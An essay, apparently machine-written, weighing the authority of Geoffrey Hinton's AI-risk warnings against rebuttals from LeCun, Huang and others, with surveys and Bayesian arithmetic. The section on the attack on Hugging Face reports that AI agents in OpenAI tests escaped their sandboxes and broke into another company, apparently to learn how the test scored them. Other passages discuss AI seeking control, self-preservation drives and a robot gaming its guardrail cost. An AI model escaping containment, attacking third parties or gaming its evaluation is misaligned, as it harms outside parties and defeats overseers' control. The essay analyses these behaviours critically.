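A useful count would start with a large sample of stories since 2023 that mention extinction or loss of control. Researchers would record whether each story names a pioneer and whether the pioneer was the reason for it. A report on a new law that quotes Hinton in its final paragraph would have appeared without him, while a report on his latest interview would not. Researchers would also have to group all retellings of the same interview, or they would greatly overstate how often Hinton had spoken.

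The reasons the warnings made news may well have changed over time. In 2023 there were few incidents that showed the danger, so journalists reported a scientist's resignation instead. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, newspapers had a specific incident to report and could have run the story without Hinton's warnings. If the pioneers' share of stories about AI's dangers has fallen since then, journalists needed them mainly while there was little else to report. If their share has not fallen, the press was at least as interested in the pioneers themselves as in the danger.

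## How much weight the title "godfather of AI" should carry

Few newspaper readers can check an argument about backpropagation, so reporters who covered Hinton's warnings first had to explain why he was worth hearing. Most called him the "godfather of AI". The title is older than the warnings and originally referred only to deep learning. In 2018 Ford introduced Hinton as "sometimes known as the Godfather of Deep Learning". A week after the Turing Award announcement, Vanian (2019) called Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the "godfathers of deep learning" in *Fortune*. In May 2023 the *New York Times* called Hinton "The Godfather of A.I." in its headline about his departure from Google.

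"Godfather of AI" is a broader title than "godfather of deep learning", because deep learning is only one branch of AI. Hinton was eight in 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others organised the Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name. For decades afterwards most leading researchers wrote programs that followed explicit rules, an approach he opposed. The broader title makes him sound like an authority on what AI will do to the world rather than on how neural networks learn. Most readers first saw it in the same spring that he began to make claims about AI's effects on the world.

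The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes the story of how Hinton became the godfather as having "reached mythic status in the tech world". Hinton's own account of his work is more modest. In a history interview for the University of Edinburgh, he listed his main contributions, all of which concern how to make networks learn. They include representing words as patterns of activity across many nodes, and finding ways to train models whose probabilities are too hard to compute exactly. He said only that he "was involved in introducing" backpropagation, and he has credited the basic idea to Rumelhart.

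Others have a claim to the title too. Journalists call Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the photograph collection used in the 2012 contest, the "godmother of AI". In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* profiled Jürgen Schmidhuber under the headline *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*. Schmidhuber has complained for years that the three laureates cite one another and neglect those who had the ideas first. He points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko trained networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s, and that the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the method behind backpropagation in 1970.

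Schmidhuber has a case, at least on backpropagation, since the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences itself wrote that Hinton and his colleagues "reinvented" it. But the dispute is about credit for past work. Hinton helped reinvent the method in 1986 and then used it for almost forty years, so he knows it about as well as the person who published it first. If Schmidhuber were right on every point, Hinton would be a less original scientist, but his opinion of what networks can do would be worth just as much.

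### Four claims in one warning

Hinton's warning combines at least four claims: neural networks can equal and surpass human abilities, they will do so fairly soon, very capable systems will tend to seek control, and people will fail to stop them. His technical expertise may not extend to all four, just as a chemist who discovers a painkiller knows how it acts on a nerve but may not know how many patients will become addicted or what regulators will do about it.

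Having built the technology helps most in judging the claim about AI's abilities. Hinton and Bengio believed in neural networks when their colleagues did not. As late as 2009, a referee rejected a paper Bengio had sent to a machine-learning conference because it was about neural networks, according to Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper retelling an interview Hinton gave the *Guardian* in October 2026. Hinton and Bengio were right about neural networks, but they did not foresee how far the method would go. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, doubts in a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026) that even Hinton had "gotten the whole picture" then. Wright thinks the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach.

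Deep-learning pioneers have less of an advantage in predicting how fast AI will progress, because progress also depends on money, chips and data. Hinton's forecast shows how little evidence there is for such predictions. In December 2024, according to the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be smarter than people in five to twenty years. He then remembered that this had been his guess a year earlier, and changed it to four to nineteen.

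Whether a trained system will seek control is partly a technical question, but designing a learning procedure does not tell someone what a system will learn from it. In the same interview, Hinton compared making such a system behave well to bringing up a child. Researchers who study alignment full-time are better placed to judge this question than Hinton, who spent his career on learning procedures. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In a September 2026 post, he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His estimate is at least as gloomy as Hinton's. However, Anthropic was then weeks from selling shares to the public, and many people took his post for either a blunder or clever marketing.

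If anyone can predict how societies will respond to AI, it is probably economists, political scientists and historians. Hinton predicts mass unemployment, but he admits that when he looks ten years ahead, "We have no idea what's going to happen" (Fore, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*).

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments the experts make against each other, the number of other experts on each side, the opinions of people qualified to judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

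Prizes and degrees belong to the third kind of evidence. So does the title "godfather of AI", if the headline writers who use it are qualified to judge expertise. The title is weak evidence for trusting Hinton over LeCun, or the reverse, because both have it and both have the Turing Award. Goldman thought novices could learn something from arguments they didn't fully understand by watching which expert answers the other's objections and which merely repeats himself. He also saw that this method may favor a good debater over a good scientist.

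Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skill. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and then made large claims for vitamin C as a medicine. Ballantyne noticed that many important questions are hybrids, which nobody can answer from within a single field. Whether AI will escape human control is clearly one of them, so LeCun is trespassing too when he says that it won't, as is any economist who has a view on it. They needn't all keep quiet, but they should be less confident than they are in their own fields and work with people who know the other parts of the question.

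In the Nobel interview, Hinton recalled that when he was about nine, he heard his father discuss continental drift on the radio. Alfred Wegener, a climatologist, had collected matching fossils and soils from both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists dismissed him as an outsider talking nonsense, but he was right. Hinton compares this to the treatment of neural networks, and the example helped him persist. He describes himself as "very good at ignoring what other people say", which served him well in the 1990s. But in the same interview he tells young researchers that most of their ideas that go against everyone else's opinion will be wrong. Among stubborn scientists, only those who turn out to be right win prizes, so a Nobel Prize is a poor guide to whether its holder's next unpopular belief is true.

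Hinton's claims about consciousness are a good test of how much weight the title should carry. He already believed in 2025 that AI might be conscious, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, and in an interview published on 19 October 2026 he told the *Telegraph* that today's systems are. The same day, *Nature* published a commentary by the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block, who have all worked on consciousness for decades. As IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports, they argued that existing AI systems are not conscious and that intelligence alone is not enough evidence of experience.

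Hinton isn't a complete stranger to the subject. He calls himself "really a psychologist trying to understand how the brain works". Specialists in consciousness also disagree widely, and Tononi's theory has fierce critics among neuroscientists. But Hinton's expertise is in what a network computes, and the dispute is over whether any such computation is accompanied by experience. His fame adds almost no weight to his view on that question, and a reader should side with the specialists or withhold judgment.

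He is also less sure what the systems' words reveal than his claim might suggest. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written the equivalent of "oh my God", and he told the *Guardian* that month that of course they did not really mean it and were imitating our words, according to Ajker Patrika. This doesn't contradict his claim, since a conscious system could still imitate a phrase, but it leaves the claim with rather little support. Someone who thinks he is wrong about consciousness need not change their mind about the risk, but they have reason to be wary when he sounds certain outside his field.

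### What a second warner adds

Goldman's second kind of evidence is the number of experts on each side, and here arithmetic helps. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader starts with a 5 per cent probability that AI poses a serious existential risk, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that an eminent scientist is three times as likely to warn if the risk is serious as if it is not. One warning then multiplies the odds by 3:

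1/19 × 3 = 3/19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14 per cent

| Who has spoken | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 5 per cent |
| One warner | 3 | 14 per cent |
| Two independent warners | 3 × 3 = 9 | 32 per cent |
| Two warners who share most of their evidence | 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 | 16 per cent |
| Two independent warners and an equally weighty dissenter | 3 × 3 × ⅓ = 3 | 14 per cent |

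A second warner more than doubles the probability that the warning is right if he reached his view separately, but barely changes it if he is working from the same evidence. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

Bengio thinks for himself, but he and Hinton changed their minds within months of each other after seeing much the same systems, and Bengio borrowed one of Hinton's arguments. The right ratio for the second man is therefore probably closer to 1.2 than to 3. LeCun thinks present systems are far too limited to be a threat, but he saw the same systems, so his view isn't fully independent either.

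The ratio of 3 is also too high for some of the four claims and too low for others. Hinton's opinion might deserve a ratio of 10 on what networks can do but 1.1 on how governments will behave, about what any well-read person his age would deserve.

A bigger problem is that readers hear only from the scientists who make news. Suppose there are ten scientists of this rank, and that each of them will warn the public with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it is not. A reader who had picked one of them in advance, and then heard that person warn, would have evidence with a ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3. But a newspaper reader didn't pick anyone in advance. The press finds whoever is warning, so all the reader learns is that at least one of the ten has warned:

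if the risk is serious: 1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999

if it is not: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.893

0.9999 / 0.893 ≈ 1.1

A famous scientist would almost certainly be raising the alarm whether or not the danger was real, so the headline "godfather of AI warns of extinction" should raise this reader's estimate from 5 per cent to less than 6.

The remedy is to find out what the others think. On the same assumptions, each scientist who warns multiplies the odds by 3, and each one who doesn't halves them (0.4/0.8). If six of the ten warn, the combined ratio is about 46, and the probability rises from 5 per cent to about 71. If only two do, it falls to about 0.2 per cent. These figures are too extreme, because they treat all ten as independent, but they show that counting how many scientists warn is much more informative than quoting one of them. Two of the three Turing laureates warn, which would give 19 per cent,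 or less after allowing for the evidence they share. However, three is a small sample, and the result depends heavily on who else counts as a godfather.

### The radiologists

Hinton made his best-known failed forecast in 2016. At a conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists at once because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

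Ten years later, AI is used in nearly every area of radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. Jensen Huang, whose company makes most of the chips used to train AI, likes to cite the case. He distinguishes a job's tasks, such as reading scans, from its purpose, which for radiologists is to diagnose disease. Hinton has since admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis.

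He was roughly right about the technology but wrong about the profession. Such a mistake is more harmful coming from someone famous, because training a radiologist takes around a decade. If medical schools had followed his advice, today's shortage of radiologists would be much worse.

According to Ajker Patrika, Huang went further and said that he likes Hinton very much but hates his predictions, which he said had all proved wrong. That isn't true. Hinton predicted for decades that large neural networks would do remarkable things if they had enough computing power, and this is one of the most successful forecasts in the history of computing. In 2018 he also underestimated how fast AI would learn to hold a conversation, which is the opposite of the mistake Huang accuses him of. Huang and Hinton's admirers both cherry-pick their favourite examples. Together, the examples suggest that Hinton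 is a good judge of what networks will eventually be able to do, but an unreliable one of when they will do it and how people will use the results.

His record gives mixed support to the warning about loss of control, which depends equally on a claim about AI's abilities and on how companies, governments and defenders will react. His record on abilities is strong, but his clearest mistake was a forecast that ignored how institutions adapt.

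### The 10 to 20 per cent

Hinton has never derived his p(doom) from anything. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in April 2025 he put the chance of AI taking over between 1 and 99 per cent and called 10 to 20 per cent a "wild guess". In a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he gave 20 per cent within 20 years and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings" (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*). He said much the same to CNN in August 2026 and to the Indian broadcaster NDTV in September.

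The event being estimated also differs between reports. Nolan writes of AI taking control, Digital Watch of catastrophic harm to humanity, and others of societal collapse or extinction. Hinton is careful about many distinctions, but he has let the same two numbers be used for all of these outcomes.

On 23 September 2026 the *New York Times* published a podcast in which Ezra Klein put the estimate to Huang. Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). He said the figure was not grounded in research, and that such predictions were hurtful and might scare young people out of going to college. He also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible (Dina 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

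Huang is right that Hinton's number carries authority because of who Hinton is. Hinton would presumably agree, since he calls it a guess. But Huang has also said that there is a 0 per cent chance of AI destroying the world by 2030, and he has no formula either. Zero is a much stronger claim than 10 to 20 per cent, because it leaves no room for error. Hinton told CNN that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before (Geo News, 2026), which counts against Huang's figure at least as much as Hinton's. Hinton also told NDTV that Huang has a large financial interest, since "obviously he wants to sell more chips" (NDTV Profit, *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*).

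The two forecasts are closer than the quarrel suggests, because they cover different periods. If Hinton's 20 per cent risk within 20 years were spread evenly, it would be about 1.1 per cent a year and a little under 5 per cent by the end of 2030. Most of the danger he describes would come only after AI had overtaken people, so the risk in the early years should be lower than that. Huang is also concerned about present systems. He told Klein that if the laboratories cannot contain their experiments "we have to shut the labs down", and he supports outside safety auditors.

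Hinton answered his critics in the *Guardian* interview that October, saying you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he added, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He was not predicting a particular event, and he said that with an AI takeover "you don't get a second chance".

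This argument is stronger than the estimate it defends. Nobody would board the bus at a 1 per cent risk of a crash either. Even at one in a thousand, a passenger who rode twice a day could expect a crash in under a year and a half. Hinton's estimate could be too high by a factor of a hundred and the argument would still work, although it would fail if the true figure were one in many millions. The dispute with Huang is about whether the risk is negligible, and debating 10 or 20 per cent distracts from that.

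The bus comparison has two weaknesses. A passenger who stays off the bus loses only a little time, whereas people who forgo advanced AI may lose medicines and much else that Hinton himself expects from it. That is a reason to ask how much each delay would improve safety. A passenger can also decide alone, but if one company or country declines to build AI, others may go ahead and expose everyone to the danger anyway. That is a reason for international agreements, and Hinton reaches roughly the same conclusion.

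### What the rest of the field thinks

A survey can in principle avoid the selection problem because it also counts scientists who don't speak publicly. AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran the largest ones. In 2022 it asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median answer among the 738 respondents was 5 per cent. Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

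By this measure Hinton is gloomier than the typical researcher, but a great many of his less famous colleagues would give a number in his range. LeCun's estimate is effectively zero, which in ratio terms is further from the middle of the field than Hinton's. A layperson who had never heard of either man could conclude from these surveys that the risk deserves serious attention.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey results. Only about one in six of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The answers also shifted with the wording of the questions, which suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion. These researchers are also speaking outside their expertise, as much as the pioneers are. The median of their answers is still a gut feeling, though it doesn't depend on any one person's.

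For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent did AI safety research. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate such risks. About half expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 35 per cent believed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly.

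Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and they tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own, that the risks are overstated and that an off switch would be enough. Others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control, and they tended to reject all three beliefs. The clusters resemble the positions of LeCun and Hinton closely enough to suggest that their dispute is a more public version of one found across the field.

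He also tested respondents' familiarity with terms including "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals. According to the paper's table, 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. (The abstract gives a conflicting figure, that only 21 per cent had heard of it at all.) So most of these experts were barely familiar with the central argument in the warning they were assessing. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with it.

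Field takes this as a sign that better explanation would make experts more concerned. It might, but the correlation could also arise because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and make a career of it, just as people who study theology are more likely to believe in God. The sample was also small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship that Field himself belonged to. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for the academics.

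The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A reader who discounts the safety researchers because they chose their field out of worry should also discount the academics, because most of them had dismissed or accepted an argument without studying it.

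## Rebuttals from equally eminent scientists

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has rejected the idea that AI poses an existential risk for as long as they have warned of it. In June 2023 he called it "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In October 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

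Four of his five main arguments are about how AI will behave, and the fifth is about who profits from the warnings, so a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

### Language models lack a model of the world

LeCun thinks large language models are the wrong kind of machine to worry about. In a January 2024 TIME interview, *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, he said that they do not understand the real world, cannot really reason, and cannot plan anything beyond what they have been trained on. A baby learns in its first months how objects behave. LeCun calls this knowledge a world model, and it lets people predict what will happen if they let go of a cup. Nobody knows how to make a machine learn one just by watching. Once somebody does, he expects cat-level intelligence first and human-level intelligence much later.

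He supports this with a calculation. A language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the capacity of the optic nerve at 20 million bytes per second:

text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model, although a person would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text.

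This has the same flaw as Hinton's figures for how much copies of a network can share, because it measures how much a channel can carry, not how much anyone learns from it. Most of what a child sees each second is what she saw the second before. Children born blind receive only a tiny fraction of this data and still grow up with ordinary common sense, so the quantity of visual data can't be what produces it. LeCun may still be right that moving about in the world teaches people things they could never learn from text.

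LeCun has himself narrowed his claims about language models. Park reported that in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he said today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That is a big exception. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched its hardest set of mathematics problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Six days before LeCun spoke, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

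| What LeCun said in January 2024 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| They can't really reason | Wrong for mathematics and programming, by his own later account |
| They can't plan beyond their training | Much weaker, since AI agents have carried out long attacks on real companies |
| They can't invent new things | Doubtful in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| They don't understand the physical world | Untouched by these results |
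| They need enormous amounts of data to learn | Untouched by these results |

Mathematics and programming are unusual because a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can give a model endless practice with reliable grading. Success there doesn't show that a model could clear the table in a kitchen it has never seen. But an AI system may not need to understand kitchens to be dangerous. It would need to understand computers to break into them or people to manipulate them, and there is a great deal of text about people.

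One of LeCun's forecasts has also done badly. He predicted in a public debate in June 2023 that language models would soon be obsolete, according to a commenter on an online account of the event. In January 2026 they still underlay all the leading AI models, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported LeCun's claim at Davos that they will never reach humanlike intelligence. In the same report, Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, said that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement of May 2023, so he evidently thinks a danger can be both distant and serious.

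At the Paris university Sciences Po in September 2026, LeCun granted that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge, though not within three years, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). His first argument is therefore about timing. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build the kind of machine he thinks could reach that level. Its design, JEPA, learns an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how that will change, whereas a language model predicts the next word. Alliancy's report ends by observing that, by LeCun's own reasoning, world models like JEPA seem to be the ones to worry about. So he has to argue that such machines will be safe, which is the aim of his next three arguments.

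### Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate

LeCun told TIME that the first fallacy in the case for alarm is the idea that an intelligent system will want to take control. He said the smartest people are rarely in charge, and that many brilliant problem-solvers, including himself, have no desire to be anyone's boss. He argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which live mostly alone, lack that drive. Engineers, he said, would have no reason to build it into a machine.

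He is right about people, and his argument is a good reply to films in which a computer comes to hate its makers. But it doesn't answer Hinton, who never supposed that machines would inherit a primate's ambition. Hinton argues that control is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek it without wanting it for its own sake. Bengio made a similar point in May 2026, when he warned of machines with their own "preservation goals", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. A system may try to avoid being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off.

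The orangutan is an awkward example for LeCun. Orangutans are critically endangered, largely because people have cut down their forests for timber and palm oil. Few of those people wanted to dominate orangutans, but they wanted the land and were better at getting it.

LeCun's premise that intelligence has no connection with wanting power also works against him, because intelligence then presumably has no connection with wanting to be kind. Philosophers call the general idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The warners rely on it. LeCun seems to accept the reassuring half of the thesis while also believing that intelligence is generally beneficial. To hold both views, he needs a further reason to expect clever machines to have good goals.

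### People will build in the goals and the guardrails

LeCun also argued to TIME that people set AI systems' goals, and he thinks it would be "really stupid" to build in a goal of dominating us.

This is only loosely true of today's language models. Developers choose what to reward, but training determines what the network ends up doing. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune these models not to give dangerous answers, but Bengio had pointed out in 2023 that users got round such restrictions within months.

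LeCun has a better answer for the machines he wants to build. He set it out in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Such a machine would use its world model to predict the result of each plan it might follow, and would then choose the plan with the lowest cost:

total cost of a plan = task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost measures how far the plan falls short of what the user asked for. The guardrail cost, which engineers write and the machine can't alter, is high for any plan that would hurt someone. This improves on fine-tuning because the machine applies the guardrail to every plan it considers, instead of relying on good behaviour to carry over from training.

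The difficulty is in writing the guardrail. Suppose that a kitchen robot has to fetch a pan, and the engineers impose a cost of 100 for moving a hot pan near a person. With invented numbers, the robot compares three plans:

- **Carry the pan past the cook:** task cost 2 for the time taken, guardrail cost 100, total 102.
- **Wait until the cook leaves:** task cost 20, guardrail cost 0, total 20.
- **Set off the smoke alarm so that the cook leaves:** task cost 3, guardrail cost 0, total 3.

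The kitchen robot sets off the alarm. Its engineers can add a penalty for false alarms, and then for the next trick, and for a kitchen robot this may be good enough. But guardrails of this kind become less reliable as machines become more capable. A machine that plans better than its designers will find plans they didn't think of, and Hinton and Bengio worry about that case.

When asked about malicious users of AI, Yann LeCun predicted a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI", which the good side would win by staying ahead. That assumes defenders can use their lead before an attack succeeds, and in some fields, such as biology, an attacker may need only one success.

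### Engineers will remove the danger step by step

LeCun also expects any danger to appear early, while it is still small. Machines will reach the intelligence of a rat and then a dog before they reach ours, according to *Yann LeCun considère les craintes d'une "IA-pocalypse" ou d'une extinction de l'humanité* (2026), a French trade article that contrasts his views with those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The article also gives a historical argument for his side, that people made aircraft, cars and nuclear power safe by building them and improving them after failures, rather than by designing a perfect system in advance. In Seoul, LeCun said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

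The history of jets supports LeCun's argument that engineers learn from failure. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue around openings in the pressurised cabin, which engineers had not understood well enough, and later aircraft were built to withstand it. But this worked because the crashes left everyone else alive to learn from them, and Hinton argues that nobody would be able to do the same after an AI takeover.

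LeCun's condition, "given proper safety standards", also matters more than he seems to allow. Jets are safe partly because a government agency must certify each type of engine before any airline can use it, and can ground the fleet afterwards. LeCun told his Sciences Po audience that governments should use existing rules to regulate applications of AI, such as health care and transport, but should not regulate the technology itself. Aviation authorities regulate both the technology and its use. Someone persuaded by the comparison with jets should probably agree more with Hinton, who wants an agency to approve powerful models before their release.

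His forecast of gradual progress may still be right. Gradual progress would give people time to react, but that would help only if they acted.

### Two readings of the attack on Hugging Face

Over three days in July 2026, AI agents escaped the closed environments, or sandboxes, where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible.

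LeCun blames the people in charge. He told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that such incidents are "totally preventable". According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, Hinton compares the attack to Three Mile Island and expects a disaster comparable to Chernobyl by the end of 2027. He thinks people could recover from it, and that it might finally make them pay attention.

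LeCun's claim that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" is true of their final goal. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored the agents, and they would have had no reason to investigate the scoring if OpenAI had not set them the test. But nobody had asked them to attack another company. They took that step towards a goal that people had given them, which is what Hinton means by a subgoal. The two men therefore disagree less about what happened than about whether agents that take unrequested steps towards an assigned goal are still doing what they were asked to do.

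LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, but it is less clear why this should reassure anyone. He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, and those laboratories would have to build the guardrails. Perfil's opinion column *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible, and not "a bunch of agents". Bessent concluded that companies must answer for such incidents, while LeCun saw nothing to fear.

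Hinton's comparison supports LeCun more than Hinton may have intended. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the main problems were with people, not equipment, and the American nuclear industry became more careful afterwards. Seven years later, a Soviet reactor of a different design exploded at Chernobyl. Likewise, better practices at OpenAI would not help a laboratory that didn't adopt them.

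### Regulatory capture and open source

LeCun is more worried about regulatory capture than about extinction, as De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The worry is that leading AI companies would frighten governments into rules too expensive for small companies and open-source projects to follow. Open-source projects release a model's weights so that anyone can run and adapt it.

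Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team in 2011, had long compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. His greatest fear, he wrote in his newsletter, was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let lobbyists push through rules that suppress open source, according to VentureBeat.

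The four men then argued in public for several days, mostly on X. Hinton replied that his departure from Google did not fit the conspiracy theory. LeCun told Hinton and Bengio that they were unintentionally helping companies that wanted to keep AI research closed. Hinton answered that LeCun must be giving enormous weight to his own opinion and hardly any to the opinions of equally qualified colleagues. This is a fair criticism of anyone who puts a disputed risk near zero or near 100%.

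LeCun did not go as far as Ng. "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," he wrote. He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to think AI was safe only in their own hands. A week earlier, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had called on companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Such a rule would heavily burden the leading laboratories, so their lobbyists would be unlikely to want it.

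Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng remained friends. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, and wrote in the caption that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends. Ng posted one from Hinton's retirement party.

As a charge about motives, regulatory capture hardly applies to Hinton and Bengio, but it can happen without dishonest scientists. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists sincerely thought that drinking on Sunday was wrong, and the bootleggers made money when the shops were shut. Hinton and Bengio could likewise be sincere, and right about the danger, and still help to pass a law that mainly protects OpenAI. A rule is less likely to have that effect if it spares small developers and the largest companies are fighting it.

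By October 2026 LeCun was directing most of his criticism at Amodei, who had called for slower AI development. He told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" and "crazy", and he blamed effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes existential risk seriously, for "paranoia" inside the laboratories. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. The movement's followers may well have too much influence in some companies, but the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, and Hinton and Bengio did not get theirs from the movement.

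LeCun also gave two accounts of the companies' warnings that don't fit together easily. He told the Sciences Po audience that those who want to restrict open source are trying to capture the market under cover of ethics. He told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Both could be true if the warnings repel customers and impress regulators, but that would be an odd gamble for a company that needs both. According to Perfil, he also called Amodei "honest", which fits a sincere warning better than a self-interested one.

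LeCun has interests of his own. Meta was giving its models away when he defended open source, and AMI Labs now competes with the companies he attacks. But his case for open source doesn't depend on whether he is right about extinction. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and thinks it would be dangerous for a few American companies to control them, for the same reason that a country needs a diverse press. He is promoting Tapestry, a project to build a free model trained on the world's public data. The governments supporting it include those of India, Japan and Vietnam.

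Those who warn about AI accept much of this, but they object that a company can't take back weights once it has released them. When TIME asked about bioweapons, LeCun cited a new report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that language models of the time gave no significant help to people planning an attack. He added that future systems "are a different story". Such systems now exist to some extent. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the safety report for its Mythos 5 model that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company has an interest in seeming careful, but LeCun can no longer base his case on the RAND result.

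He also complains that the warnings themselves do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and then cause human extinction. Frightening children over nothing would be wrong, but that objection applies to any false warning, and he and Hinton disagree about whether this one is false.

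### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and LeCun debated before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

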